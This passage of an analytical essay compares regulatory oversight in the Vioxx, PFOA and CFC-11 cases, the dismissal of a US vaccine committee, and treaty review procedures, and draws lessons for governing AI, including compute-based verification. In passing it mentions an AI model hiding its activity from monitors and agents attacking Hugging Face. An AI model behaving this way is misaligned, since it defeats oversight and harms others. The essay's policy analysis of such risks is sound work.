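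The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004 without an order from the FDA. In 2005, David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They projected that range from risk ratios and prescription numbers rather than counting patients, but even far fewer cases would mean that waiting did serious harm.

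### What Merck knew

The VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. In December 2005, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an "expression of concern", a formal warning to readers that an article may be unreliable. The journal's editors had seen an internal memo, revealed in lawsuits against Merck, showing that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three cases by July 2000, more than four months before publication.

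The three missing cases raised the total only from 17 to 20, but they were all among the 96% of patients who did not already need aspirin for their hearts. The paper had reported that the extra heart attacks were mainly among the other 4%, who should already have been taking it. With the missing cases included, the count among the 96% was 12 on Vioxx against four on naproxen. A doctor could have wrongly concluded from the paper that the finding did not concern a patient with no history of heart trouble.

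Merck and the authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems, which they said they had set in advance. They also said including the cases would not have changed the conclusions. Merck had given the cases to the FDA, which discussed them at the public meeting in February 2001. In March 2006 the journal's editors answered that the cut-off for heart problems came a month before the one for stomach problems, and that nobody had told them this.

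Merck's point about the FDA is fair, because the company did not hide data from the regulator. Its explanation of the cut-off is weaker, because counting the drug's benefits for longer than its harms makes the drug look better. The journal also shares some blame, since the FDA had put the full figures on its website in February 2001, nearly five years before the expression of concern.

In a second case, Merck did not promptly give the FDA an analysis of deaths in its trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems. The analysis, from April 2001, counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those on placebo. Merck's report to the FDA that July counted only deaths during treatment or shortly afterwards, which made the difference look smaller. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had worked as experts for people suing Merck, described the company's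 internal documents in *JAMA* in 2008.

Merck called this account misleading and said it had informed the FDA of deaths in the trials. The account and Merck's reply may both be right, because a company can submit accurate data while leaving out the analysis that would worry a reviewer most. A reviewer needs the individual patient records, or at least a list of every analysis the company has run, to find such an omission.

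### What Congress changed in 2007

The US Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007.

| Problem in the Vioxx case | What the act added |
|---|---|
| The FDA could not order a new safety trial after approving the drug | Power to require studies when new evidence suggests a serious risk |
| Negotiating the label took 14 months | Power to order a change, with a time limit for each step |
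| There were few options between a new label and withdrawal | Power to impose conditions, such as limits on who may prescribe or receive a drug |
| Doctors could not see all the trial results | A duty to register most trials and post their results publicly, generally within a year of completion |
| The FDA relied heavily on voluntary reports and company trials | A system for searching health records, with a target of 100 million patients by July 2012 |
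| Some advisers had ties to drug companies | Limits on how many advisers with conflicts the FDA may allow to take part |

The labelling power removes the main advantage Merck had. After the FDA notifies a company of a serious risk, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees. Discussions may last another 30 days unless the FDA extends them. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to submit the new label. Without an extension, the process takes up to 90 days, about a fifth of the 427 days that the Vioxx label took after the committee meeting. If a company refuses, the FDA can seek fines of up to $250,000 per violation, which can rise to $10 million if the violation continues.

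The 90 days begin only when the FDA notifies the company, so they do not limit how long the agency can hesitate over ambiguous evidence like that of 2001. The power to require a trial is therefore at least as important, because a placebo-controlled trial ordered in 2001 could have resolved the ambiguity years before APPROVe did.

The duty to publish has worked less well. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of trials due to post results under the law had done so within a year. The posted results are also summaries, so they might not have revealed the two ways of counting deaths in the Alzheimer's trials.

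### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

A panel's advice can depend on members with ties to industry. In February 2005, FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx (rofecoxib) could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. *The New York Times* found that ten of the 32 advisers had recently consulted for makers of such drugs, and that nine of those ten had voted in favour. Without the ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against.

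In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. He cited industry influence, calling the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to Christensen, Howard and McPhillips (2026), in *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*. They note that the members had made detailed disclosures of their interests and that many of their replacements had expressed anti-vaccine views.

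The Vioxx vote suggests that disclosing a conflict does not remove it, so Kennedy was entitled to ask whether the old rules were strict enough. But a conflict over one company's vaccine is a reason to exclude a member from that vote, or at most to replace that member, not to remove all 17 members at once.

NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026) reports that the new committee recommended against vaccinating every newborn for hepatitis B. On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, without consulting even the new members. The government said that the United States recommended far more vaccines than comparable countries and that President Trump had ordered a review. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports that the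 government also argued it didn't need a vote because ACIP was a "purely advisory entity".

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March, District Judge Brian Murphy blocked the new childhood schedule, suspended the committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. US law requires such committees to be fairly balanced, and he found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines.

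In *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist makes a broader criticism, saying that Kennedy replaced the members in about two days without the usual vetting. It also says that speakers at the new committee's meetings presented evidence selectively and that CDC scientists could not present their own data. If that account is accurate, replacing the members also changed what evidence the panel saw.

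Kennedy's supporters answer that earlier governments have also replaced their scientific advisers. Malone and Malone, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, note that the Biden administration replaced two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021 and that a court rejected the challenge. Robert Malone is one of Kennedy's appointees, but the precedent is good evidence that a new government may replace its advisers. It does not show that Kennedy's replacements had the expertise the law requires.

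The government appealed the ban on the 13 members but not the decisions on the childhood schedule and the committee's votes. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), Chief Judge David Barron said at a hearing on 6 October that Murphy had not explained why he had the authority to block the members. The government's lawyer said the order kept ACIP from meeting, because a court might block any new appointees as well. The committee had by then cancelled two meetings.

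Most private health plans must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends, so the lack of a working panel can leave new vaccines uncovered. Older recommendations remain in force, and most people can still get the usual vaccines free. But Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that Moderna's new flu vaccine, which the FDA approved in August for people aged 50 and over, has no recommendation, so insurers don't have to cover it and some patients have paid for it themselves. People aged 50 to 64 are the most likely to have to pay, because Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, covers the vaccine.

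A court could intervene at ACIP because US law sets standards for federal advisory committees. Those standards do not apply to a private company's committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

The CDC formally re-established ACIP in May with a notice in the Federal Register (2026), but this did not by itself add new members. Demasi reports in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* that the committee was still suspended when the health department invited nominations on 30 October. The invitation does not specify whether the department will replace the whole panel or fill only some seats. Applications close on 31 December, 290 days after the ruling, so new members are unlikely to start before 2027.

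## PFOA: company data, a court-ordered science panel and a treaty committee

Regulators depend far more on a company for information when its chemical contaminates drinking water than when its medicine may have caused harm, because people rarely know what is in their water. A patient who has a heart attack usually knows which medicines she was taking, and her doctor can report them to a regulator.

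PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a synthetic chemical used in making Teflon and other non-stick and stain-resistant coatings. DuPont began using it in 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and some of it got into the local drinking water. Like Merck with rofecoxib, DuPont held some of the most worrying data itself. US law required the company to report those data, but they came out through a lawsuit. The lawsuit also led to a study of the people who had drunk the water. A treaty committee later considered whether PFOA use should end worldwide.

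### The duty to report a substantial risk

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies that make, process or distribute chemicals to "immediately inform" the agency if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed, unlike most of the reporting duty in California's SB 53.

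The act does not define "immediately", but EPA guidance (2003) treats a report as on time if it arrives within 30 calendar days. The period starts when any officer or employee capable of appreciating the information obtains it, so keeping it from executives does not extend the deadline. EPA's *Reporting Requirements* lists two exceptions. Companies must report emergency spills at once by telephone, and they have 90 days to report non-emergency contamination.

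EPA acknowledges that its guidance, which sets the 30-day limit, does not bind companies, although the duty to report does. According to EPA, the guidance allowed 15 working days until June 2003, so the 30-day limit did not yet apply when DuPont made its first findings.

### What DuPont found

In March 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in the young of laboratory animals. EWG, a US campaign group that has studied DuPont's internal documents, says that within two weeks DuPont announced it would move all female employees away from the chemical. By April, DuPont knew that two of five children born to exposed employees had eye defects, which it estimated was 100 times the national rate.

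The result was hard to dismiss, even though five births are a very small sample. DuPont's estimate implies a normal rate of about 0.4%, and at that rate the chance of two or more cases in five births is about 1 in 6,000. The company also had a specific reason to look for eye defects, so it had not picked out the most unusual of many illnesses. Scientists who later studied the community found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects, so this may have been a false alarm. Section 8(e) still required a report, because the threshold for reporting is reasonable evidence of a risk rather than proof.

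DuPont also tested the blood of eight pregnant workers and found measurable PFOA in seven. It found the chemical in the umbilical cord blood of one baby and in the blood of another, according to an EWG petition. The company advised exposed women to consult a doctor before becoming pregnant, the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger* reports, but it did not tell the EPA. At the time, the agency had only animal data showing that PFOA could pass from mother to fetus.

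EPA (2004) says DuPont detected PFOA in public drinking water supplies in West Virginia and Ohio as early as the mid-1980s. By 1987 the company understood that the level near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline of one part per billion.

In May 1997, the EPA used the plant's hazardous waste permit to request "known toxicological information" about PFOA from DuPont. DuPont replied a month later and left out the 1981 blood tests. The agency had the legal power to ask but could not tell that the answer was incomplete.

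Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of local residents, obtained the company's internal documents through the lawsuit, since a party to a US lawsuit can demand them from the other side. He sent copies to the EPA on 6 March 2001, nearly 20 years after the blood tests. The agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. DuPont then handed over 41 boxes of documents, most of which the EPA already had. Among the rest, EPA staff found three 1997 rat studies that they said DuPont should have reported.

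### The 2005 settlement

On 14 December 2005 the agency announced that DuPont would pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on two projects. EPA (2005) described the penalty as the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained. One project would test whether nine DuPont products break down into PFOA, and the other would support safer chemistry lessons in local schools. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e).

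One of the smaller charges was for missing the 30-day limit. By 5 August 2004 DuPont had blood test results for 12 people living near the plant, showing up to 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with a US average of about five. Its report was due on 4 September. Bilott sent the results to the EPA on 15 September, and the agency counted ten days of violation, worth $42,250.

The charge over the 1981 blood tests carried a far larger potential penalty. In a settlement memo that EPA (2013) has put online, agency staff calculated what a judge might impose for it. The last line of the table combines two of their assumptions.

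| If the judge decided that | Penalty for the 1981 data |
|---|---|
| DuPont owed the daily maximum for all 7,204 days | $183.8 million |
| Only the last five years before the complaint counted | $16.6 million |
| The silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| DuPont was right on both points | About $0.6 million |

If each of the two questions had an even chance of going either way, these four outcomes would be equally likely and their average would be about $52 million. DuPont paid a fifth of that to settle all eight charges. The comparison is a little unfair to the EPA, since a judge might also have rejected the charge as too old, and no judge had ever awarded the daily maximum under section 8(e). The agency had good reasons to settle, but other companies could see that the actual penalty was far below the theoretical one.

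### Whether the penalty could deter

The $10.25 million penalty comes to about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days. A company deciding whether to keep quiet would also consider its chance of getting caught. If it puts that chance at one in five, the expected penalty is about $2 million, and disclosure could easily cost a large manufacturer more than that in lost sales and new equipment.

The EPA expected a significant deterrent effect and had some evidence for it. Companies had submitted many more reports about chemical risks since July 2004, when the agency filed its first complaint. But that increase came before the settlement, while companies could still imagine a penalty of more than $180 million.

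Residents' lawsuits cost DuPont far more. It agreed in September 2004 to pay at least $108 million to settle the class action, according to ENN's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 illness claims. Costs like these give a company a strong reason not to contaminate drinking water, but they can also discourage it from reporting a risk, because the report may lead to lawsuits.

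DuPont's lawyers said the charges had no legal basis, and the company settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA*. DuPont argued that it had already sent the EPA similar results from animals and that the human blood tests merely confirmed them. This argument is weak because the EPA considers human data more important than animal data, and DuPont had taken the danger seriously enough to move its female employees.

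DuPont had a better case on the drinking water data. In 1991 the EPA had started a programme that let companies settle past failures to report, and DuPont claimed that its agreement under the programme covered the data. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. The EPA itself had written the unclear rules, which a company could exploit.

### The C8 Science Panel

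The EPA's case was about whether DuPont had kept silent. The residents also wanted to know whether the water had made them ill. The settlement of their class action, which a West Virginia court approved in February 2005, created a panel of three epidemiologists to find out. The panel was named after C8, another name for PFOA.

According to the C8 Science Panel's website, lawyers for the residents and for DuPont selected the members jointly, so each side could reject the other's candidates. They chose Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, David Savitz of Brown University and Kyle Steenland of Emory University.

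The panel could use data from outside DuPont. From August 2005 to July 2006 an independent company, Brookmar, surveyed about 69,000 people living near the plant and collected blood samples. Nathaniel Rich reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016 that participants received $400 each, which helps to explain why so many took part. Their blood contained an average of 83 micrograms of PFOA per litre, compared with 2 to 5 in the US population, according to the Vermont Department of Health.

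The epidemiologists could then compare people with high and low exposure in the same area. They also estimated how much PFOA people had taken in over earlier years, because a single blood test measures only the amount in the body that day. The survey relied on volunteers, a common weakness. People who were already ill may have been more likely to take part, and the survey missed those who had died.

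#### Probable links

For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" to PFOA. The settlement defined this as a connection that was more likely than not among the residents it covered, given the available scientific evidence. The panel found probable links between PFOA and six diseases.

| Date of finding | Disease |
|---|---|
| December 2011 | High blood pressure in pregnancy |
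| April 2012 | Kidney cancer and testicular cancer |
| July 2012 | Ulcerative colitis and thyroid disease |
| October 2012 | High cholesterol |

In its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012), the panel found no probable link with any of the other cancers it considered. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012) found a probable link with ulcerative colitis but not with rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, type 1 diabetes, Crohn's disease or multiple sclerosis.

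"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, a lower threshold than many scientists would require. In 2023 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. It relied mainly on animal studies and on biological changes in exposed people, and still called the human evidence on kidney and testicular cancer "limited". The C8 panel had linked PFOA to the same two cancers 11 years earlier.

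A 50% standard makes sense in a dispute over compensation, where a mistake in either direction costs one side about as much as it saves the other. It works less well for a warning, because a disease with a 40% chance of being linked to PFOA would have counted as having no link, although a doctor would probably want to know about it.

#### Consequences agreed in advance

The two sides had agreed on the consequences before they knew the panel's results. If the panel found a link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont had to accept in residents' lawsuits that PFOA can cause that disease, according to *The C8 Science Panel*, an account by Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, one of the residents' law firms. DuPont would also pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring. If the panel found no link, residents with that disease could not claim compensation for it under the settlement, the firm explains.

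DuPont could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's cancer, but it could not reopen the scientific question in every trial. That saved both sides much repetition, since thousands of people later sued. The agreement was also easier to reach in 2004 than it would have been in 2012, because each side could expect to win. DuPont had long maintained that the water was harmless, and the residents believed it was harmful.

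The arrangement was hard on residents with diseases that the panel did not link to PFOA. The panel found only that the evidence available by 2012 did not make a link more likely than not, but these residents had still given up their claims for those diseases. The law firm writes that the panel "definitively excluded" a link with all other diseases, which is a stronger claim than the panel's standard supports.

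The panel's work took about seven years and eight months from the court's approval to the last finding. The residents had agreed not to sue over their illnesses until the panel reported, so some who were seriously ill died before they could claim. Rich put the cost of the work to DuPont at $33 million, which was more than three times the EPA's penalty but about 5% of what the companies paid in 2017.

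A similar agreement could work for AI. A developer and a regulator could choose a panel together and agree that the developer will withdraw a model if the panel finds it more likely than not to hide its activity from its monitors. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive makes that kind of decision after seeing the results.

### The Stockholm Convention's review

The C8 panel's findings applied only to people covered by one lawsuit. But PFOA had spread around the world, and researchers had found it in the blood of polar bears near the North Pole, according to the Los Angeles Times article *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, requires governments to eliminate or restrict chemicals of this kind.

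The treaty's technical panel is the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee. Governments nominate its 31 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–23 September 2016* (2016). The governing body is the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the countries that have joined the treaty, normally held every two years.

| Stage | Question | Who answers it | When PFOA passed |
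|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Does the file contain the required information? | Secretariat | 2015, after the EU's proposal in June |
| Screening | Does the chemical last, build up in living things, travel far and do harm? | Committee | 23 October 2015 |
| Risk profile | Is it likely to do enough harm far from its source to warrant global action? | Committee | September 2016 |
| Evaluation of control measures | What would restrictions achieve and cost, and what are the alternatives? | Committee | October 2017, with an addendum in September 2018 |
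| Decision | Should the parties ban or restrict it? | Conference of the Parties | 3 May 2019 |

Only a party to the treaty may propose a chemical, so a scientist or campaign group with new evidence has to persuade a government first. EU governments prepared the PFOA proposal in April 2015 with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2015/633* (2015).

#### The screening criteria

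The treaty's text, which the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) reproduces, gives figures for several of the screening criteria:

- Persistence: the chemical takes more than two months to fall by half in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment.
- Accumulation: its concentration in aquatic species is more than 5,000 times that in the water around them.
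- Long-range transport: monitoring finds it far from its source, or its properties suggest that it could get there. If it travels by air, it should take more than two days to fall by half.
- Harm: there is evidence of damage to health or the environment, or toxicity data that point to potential damage.

PFOA builds up in fish to far less than 5,000 times its level in the water. But the treaty also allows other evidence of accumulation, and requires the committee to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way". People excrete PFOA very slowly. The EPA's 2005 draft assessment estimated that half of it remains in the body after 4.37 years, so about a fifth would remain ten years after a person stopped taking it in. A strict numerical test would have missed this accumulation in people.

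Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights for Friday, 23 October 2015* (2015) reports that the committee decided PFOA had passed the screening. A week later the secretariat asked governments and observers to submit information for the risk profile by 11 December, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Information on PFOA, its salts and PFOA-related compounds* (2015).

Companies and campaign groups can contribute as observers, but the committee cannot compel anyone to reply. Information on health and safety "shall not be regarded as confidential" under the treaty, so a government exchanging information under it cannot treat a health study as a trade secret. This rule would not have revealed DuPont's 1981 blood tests, because DuPont had not given them to any government.

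#### The committee's standard and the default

To move a chemical past the risk profile, the committee must find that it is "likely" to cause significant harm. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty must not prevent the proposal from going ahead. Members try to reach consensus. They can vote as a last resort, and a recommendation then needs two thirds of those voting, or 21 votes if all 31 members vote.

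The treaty sets no time limit for the committee's work. If the members cannot agree, the chemical stays legal under the treaty and they can return to it at a later meeting. If a proposal fails, a government can resubmit it. If the committee sets it aside again, the government can ask the Conference of the Parties to overrule the committee.

### Exemptions and opting out

Bloomberg Law's *UN Chemical Regulators Approve PFOA Ban, With Exemptions* (2019) reports that the Conference of the Parties approved the ban on PFOA unanimously. The exemptions included some uses in semiconductors, medical devices and firefighting foam. A country has to enter an exemption in a public register before using it, and most exemptions expire after five years unless the parties extend them. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*, an exemption for one step in making certain medicines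 can last until 2036. In a later decision under the Convention, the parties asked the countries using this exemption to justify it by December 2025.

The committee recommends exemptions, but governments decide on them. Arnika, a Czech campaign group whose criticism Chemycal republished, complained that the EU asked for an exemption for medical textiles even though the review had found it unjustified. Arnika says that even chemical industry representatives opposed the exemption, because alternatives were available. The treaty only requires governments to take "due account" of the committee's advice, so Arnika goes too far in accusing the EU of disregarding international protocol. But the episode shows that a government can undo part of a four-year review in a few days of negotiation.

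Amendments bind countries one year after the UN formally notifies them, so the PFOA ban took effect in December 2020. A country that cannot accept a ban can opt out during that year. Some countries have instead declared that no new ban binds them until they ratify it, which can take years. *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (Canada Treaty Series, 2022) shows that several bans adopted between 2011 and 2019 came into force for Canada only in August 2022. PFOA was not among them, although Canada had restricted it under its own law. The ozone treaty, by contrast, can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratification. The United States, where DuPont used PFOA, never joined the Stockholm Convention, so the ban does not apply there.

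### How the three compare

| | Section 8(e) | C8 Science Panel | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken for PFOA | Nearly 20 years for the 1981 data to reach the EPA | 7 years and 8 months | 3 years and 11 months from proposal to decision |
| Access to data | Depends on the company to report | Blood samples and medical histories from about 69,000 people | Published research and whatever governments and observers send |
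| Force | Fines for failing to report | Binding on DuPont and the residents, but only for compensation | Binding on countries that accept the ban, with exemptions |

The process with the shortest time limit had the longest delay, because only DuPont knew that the limit had started to run. The C8 panel had the best data but no power to restrict the use of PFOA. The Stockholm committee relied on research by others, including studies of residents near Parkersburg, and its work led to the only worldwide ban.

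### Whether the committee is too slow

The treaty's reviews can last much longer than the one for PFOA. According to IISD, the committee moved a group of chemicals called short-chained chlorinated paraffins on to the evaluation of control measures in 2015, nine years after they passed screening. Meanwhile, countries could keep producing them. Delay is especially harmful with chemicals that hardly break down, since each year's releases add to those already in the environment.

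The meeting schedule causes part of the delay. The committee meets once a year and normally completes one stage per meeting, so a chemical needs at least three meetings. The decision must then wait for the next Conference of the Parties. The committee finished its main evaluation of PFOA in October 2017, just after one conference and 18 months before the next. The extra work in 2018 therefore did not delay the decision, and a proposal submitted a year later could still have reached the same conference.

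For PFOA, however, the committee caused only a small part of the total delay. Nearly 38 years passed between DuPont's blood tests and the global ban. The data took almost 20 of those years to reach the EPA, and another 14 passed before any government proposed a ban. The committee and the conference took the last four, about 10% of the total.

Countries could also act without waiting for the treaty. In 2006 the EPA persuaded DuPont and seven other companies to work toward ending their use of PFOA by 2015, and the EU adopted its own restriction in 2017. The treaty mattered most for countries without such measures.

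Defenders of the staged process say it makes decisions hard to overturn. By the time governments vote, they have had several chances to comment and have settled most of the scientific questions. The unanimous vote on PFOA supports this view, as does the case of the pesticide dicofol. The committee was deadlocked on dicofol in 2015, but the parties later banned it without exemptions at the same conference where they voted on PFOA.

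The parties can still change their decisions, though. In 2025 they reopened their ban on UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, only two years after adopting it. They added an exemption for sealant tape and adhesives in aircraft, according to the South African government. The change was narrow and the ban survived, which suggests that after staged review, the finding that a chemical is dangerous is more likely to last than the details of the restrictions.

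Four years would be far too long to spend reviewing a single AI model, but some regulators can restrict a product before a careful review ends. European regulators can suspend a medicine while they assess it, whereas the Stockholm Convention has no temporary ban.

The parties could add a temporary limit to the treaty that applies to new uses as soon as the committee adopts a risk profile. Governments and companies would then have more reason to pressure the experts at that stage, which might make agreement harder. But with such a rule, a temporary limit on PFOA could have started in September 2016, more than four years before the permanent ban took effect.

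## The ozone treaty's assessment panels and drafts of an AI treaty

Many decisions made under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, don't allow countries to opt out, unlike those under the Stockholm Convention. If the parties tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, the new limit binds even parties that voted against it.

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys this ozone. Governments agreed on the first limits on CFCs while scientists were still working out how serious the damage was, so they needed a way to change the limits later. Anyone drafting an AI treaty also has to set limits that can change as scientists learn more about the risks, and has less time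 to do it.

### From an assessment to a binding limit

Article 6 of the treaty, reproduced in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires the parties to assess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Three panels now do this work permanently:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the gases that damage it.
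- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes for the gases and what they cost.

The panels advise, and the parties decide. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), calls a change to an existing limit an "adjustment" and sets out the procedure:

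1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The United Nations notifies all parties of the decision, which normally takes effect six months later.

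Suppose 70 developing and 30 developed countries vote on a proposal. If 60 developing and 14 developed countries are in favour, the proposal has 74 of the 100 votes but still fails, because it needs 16 developed countries. Neither group can impose a limit on the other, which makes it easier for a government to accept in advance that it might be outvoted.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both an adjustment and an amendment at their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. They adjusted the treaty to end CFC production in developed countries by 1996 instead of 2000. The adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The amendment added the pesticide methyl bromide and a group of CFC substitutes,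 and took effect in June 1994 for the countries that had ratified it.

Adding a new substance to the treaty can take much longer, because countries must ratify an amendment. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add HFCs, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. The adjustment rule therefore speeds up action only on dangers that governments have already agreed to regulate.

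### The CFC-11 case

The treaty required CFC production to end worldwide by 2010, with a few exceptions. Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, concluded that somebody was probably still making it.

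The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures the concentration of CFC-11 in the air at remote sites around the world. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the air on average, so if emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year (1 / 57.5). NOAA's measurements show that it fell by only 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, so emissions were replacing about half of what the atmosphere destroyed. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by 0.4% a year, so emissions were replacing about three quarters.

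Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25%.

The scientists also had to rule out explanations other than higher emissions, such as a change in winds high in the atmosphere, where sunlight breaks the gas down. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and their simulations could not reproduce this without higher emissions. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Changes in the winds could still have accounted for up to half of the estimated increase in emissions.

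Another possibility was that old foam was leaking faster. That would have required the share of the stock that leaks each year to double in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings should also have raised emissions first in developed countries, but US emissions had fallen.

Experts disagreed about how much the extra gas mattered. Ross Salawitch of the University of Maryland told the Associated Press (2018) that this was "rogue production" and would threaten the ozone layer's recovery if it continued. EFCTC, a European industry group, replied that the emissions added only about 1% to the total chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect recovery even if they continued at the same level. The change in the rate of chlorine decline is a better measure of the effect on recovery, and Montzka and colleagues calculated that the extra emissions had slowed the yearly decline in the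 lower atmosphere by about 22%. Emissions could also have kept growing if nobody had investigated.

In November 2018 the parties asked the scientific and technology panels to report on the emissions and their likely sources, with first reports due in mid-2019. Before then, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that found where much of the increase came from. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and traced polluted air back along the winds that had carried it. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, which explained at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because too few stations were near other possible sources.

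In February 2021, two more studies in *Nature* reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before 2013, and that emissions from eastern China had fallen too.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions rise | After 2012 | — |
| Montzka and colleagues submit their paper | 7 November 2017 | Nearly 5 years |
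| *Nature* publishes it | 16 May 2018 | 190 days |
| The parties' meeting ends with a request to the panels | 9 November 2018 | 177 days |
| A study traces much of the rise to eastern China | 22 May 2019 | 194 days |
| Studies report that emissions have fallen | 10 February 2021 | 630 days |

Emissions fell before the panels had finished their work. The limit was already zero, so the parties could not tighten it, and the remedy had to come from enforcement inside China. Campaigners had reported in July 2018 that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and the Chinese government stepped up its inspections. The panels' work probably helped by giving governments an account they could all accept, but publicity seems to have helped more than the formal procedure.

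The evidence came to light because CFC-11 escapes from factories and mixes into air that anyone can sample. Scientists in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan needed no permission from the producers, and other groups could check the result. *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, a co-author's account, notes that later data supported it. DuPont, by contrast, could keep its blood tests secret because no one else had them.

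### What could be measured for AI

An AI model emits nothing that a foreign laboratory can sample. The closest equivalent to sampling in published proposals is looking for the computers used to train models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. It measures computing capacity in units of the H100, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia.

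| Capacity in one place | Their estimate of how hard it is to find |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Easy |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably also relatively easy |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 H100s | Possibly quite difficult |

Governments could find smaller sites through sales records, compulsory registration and whistleblowers. The narrow supply chain would help, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips.

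But air sampling measures the harmful gas itself, while electricity use shows only that a building contains many working computers, which could be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors inside, monitoring the chips' power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the work that operators declare. All of this needs the host country's cooperation, which the scientists measuring CFC-11 did not need. These checks would also reveal little about how a model behaves, and a satellite could not have shown that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

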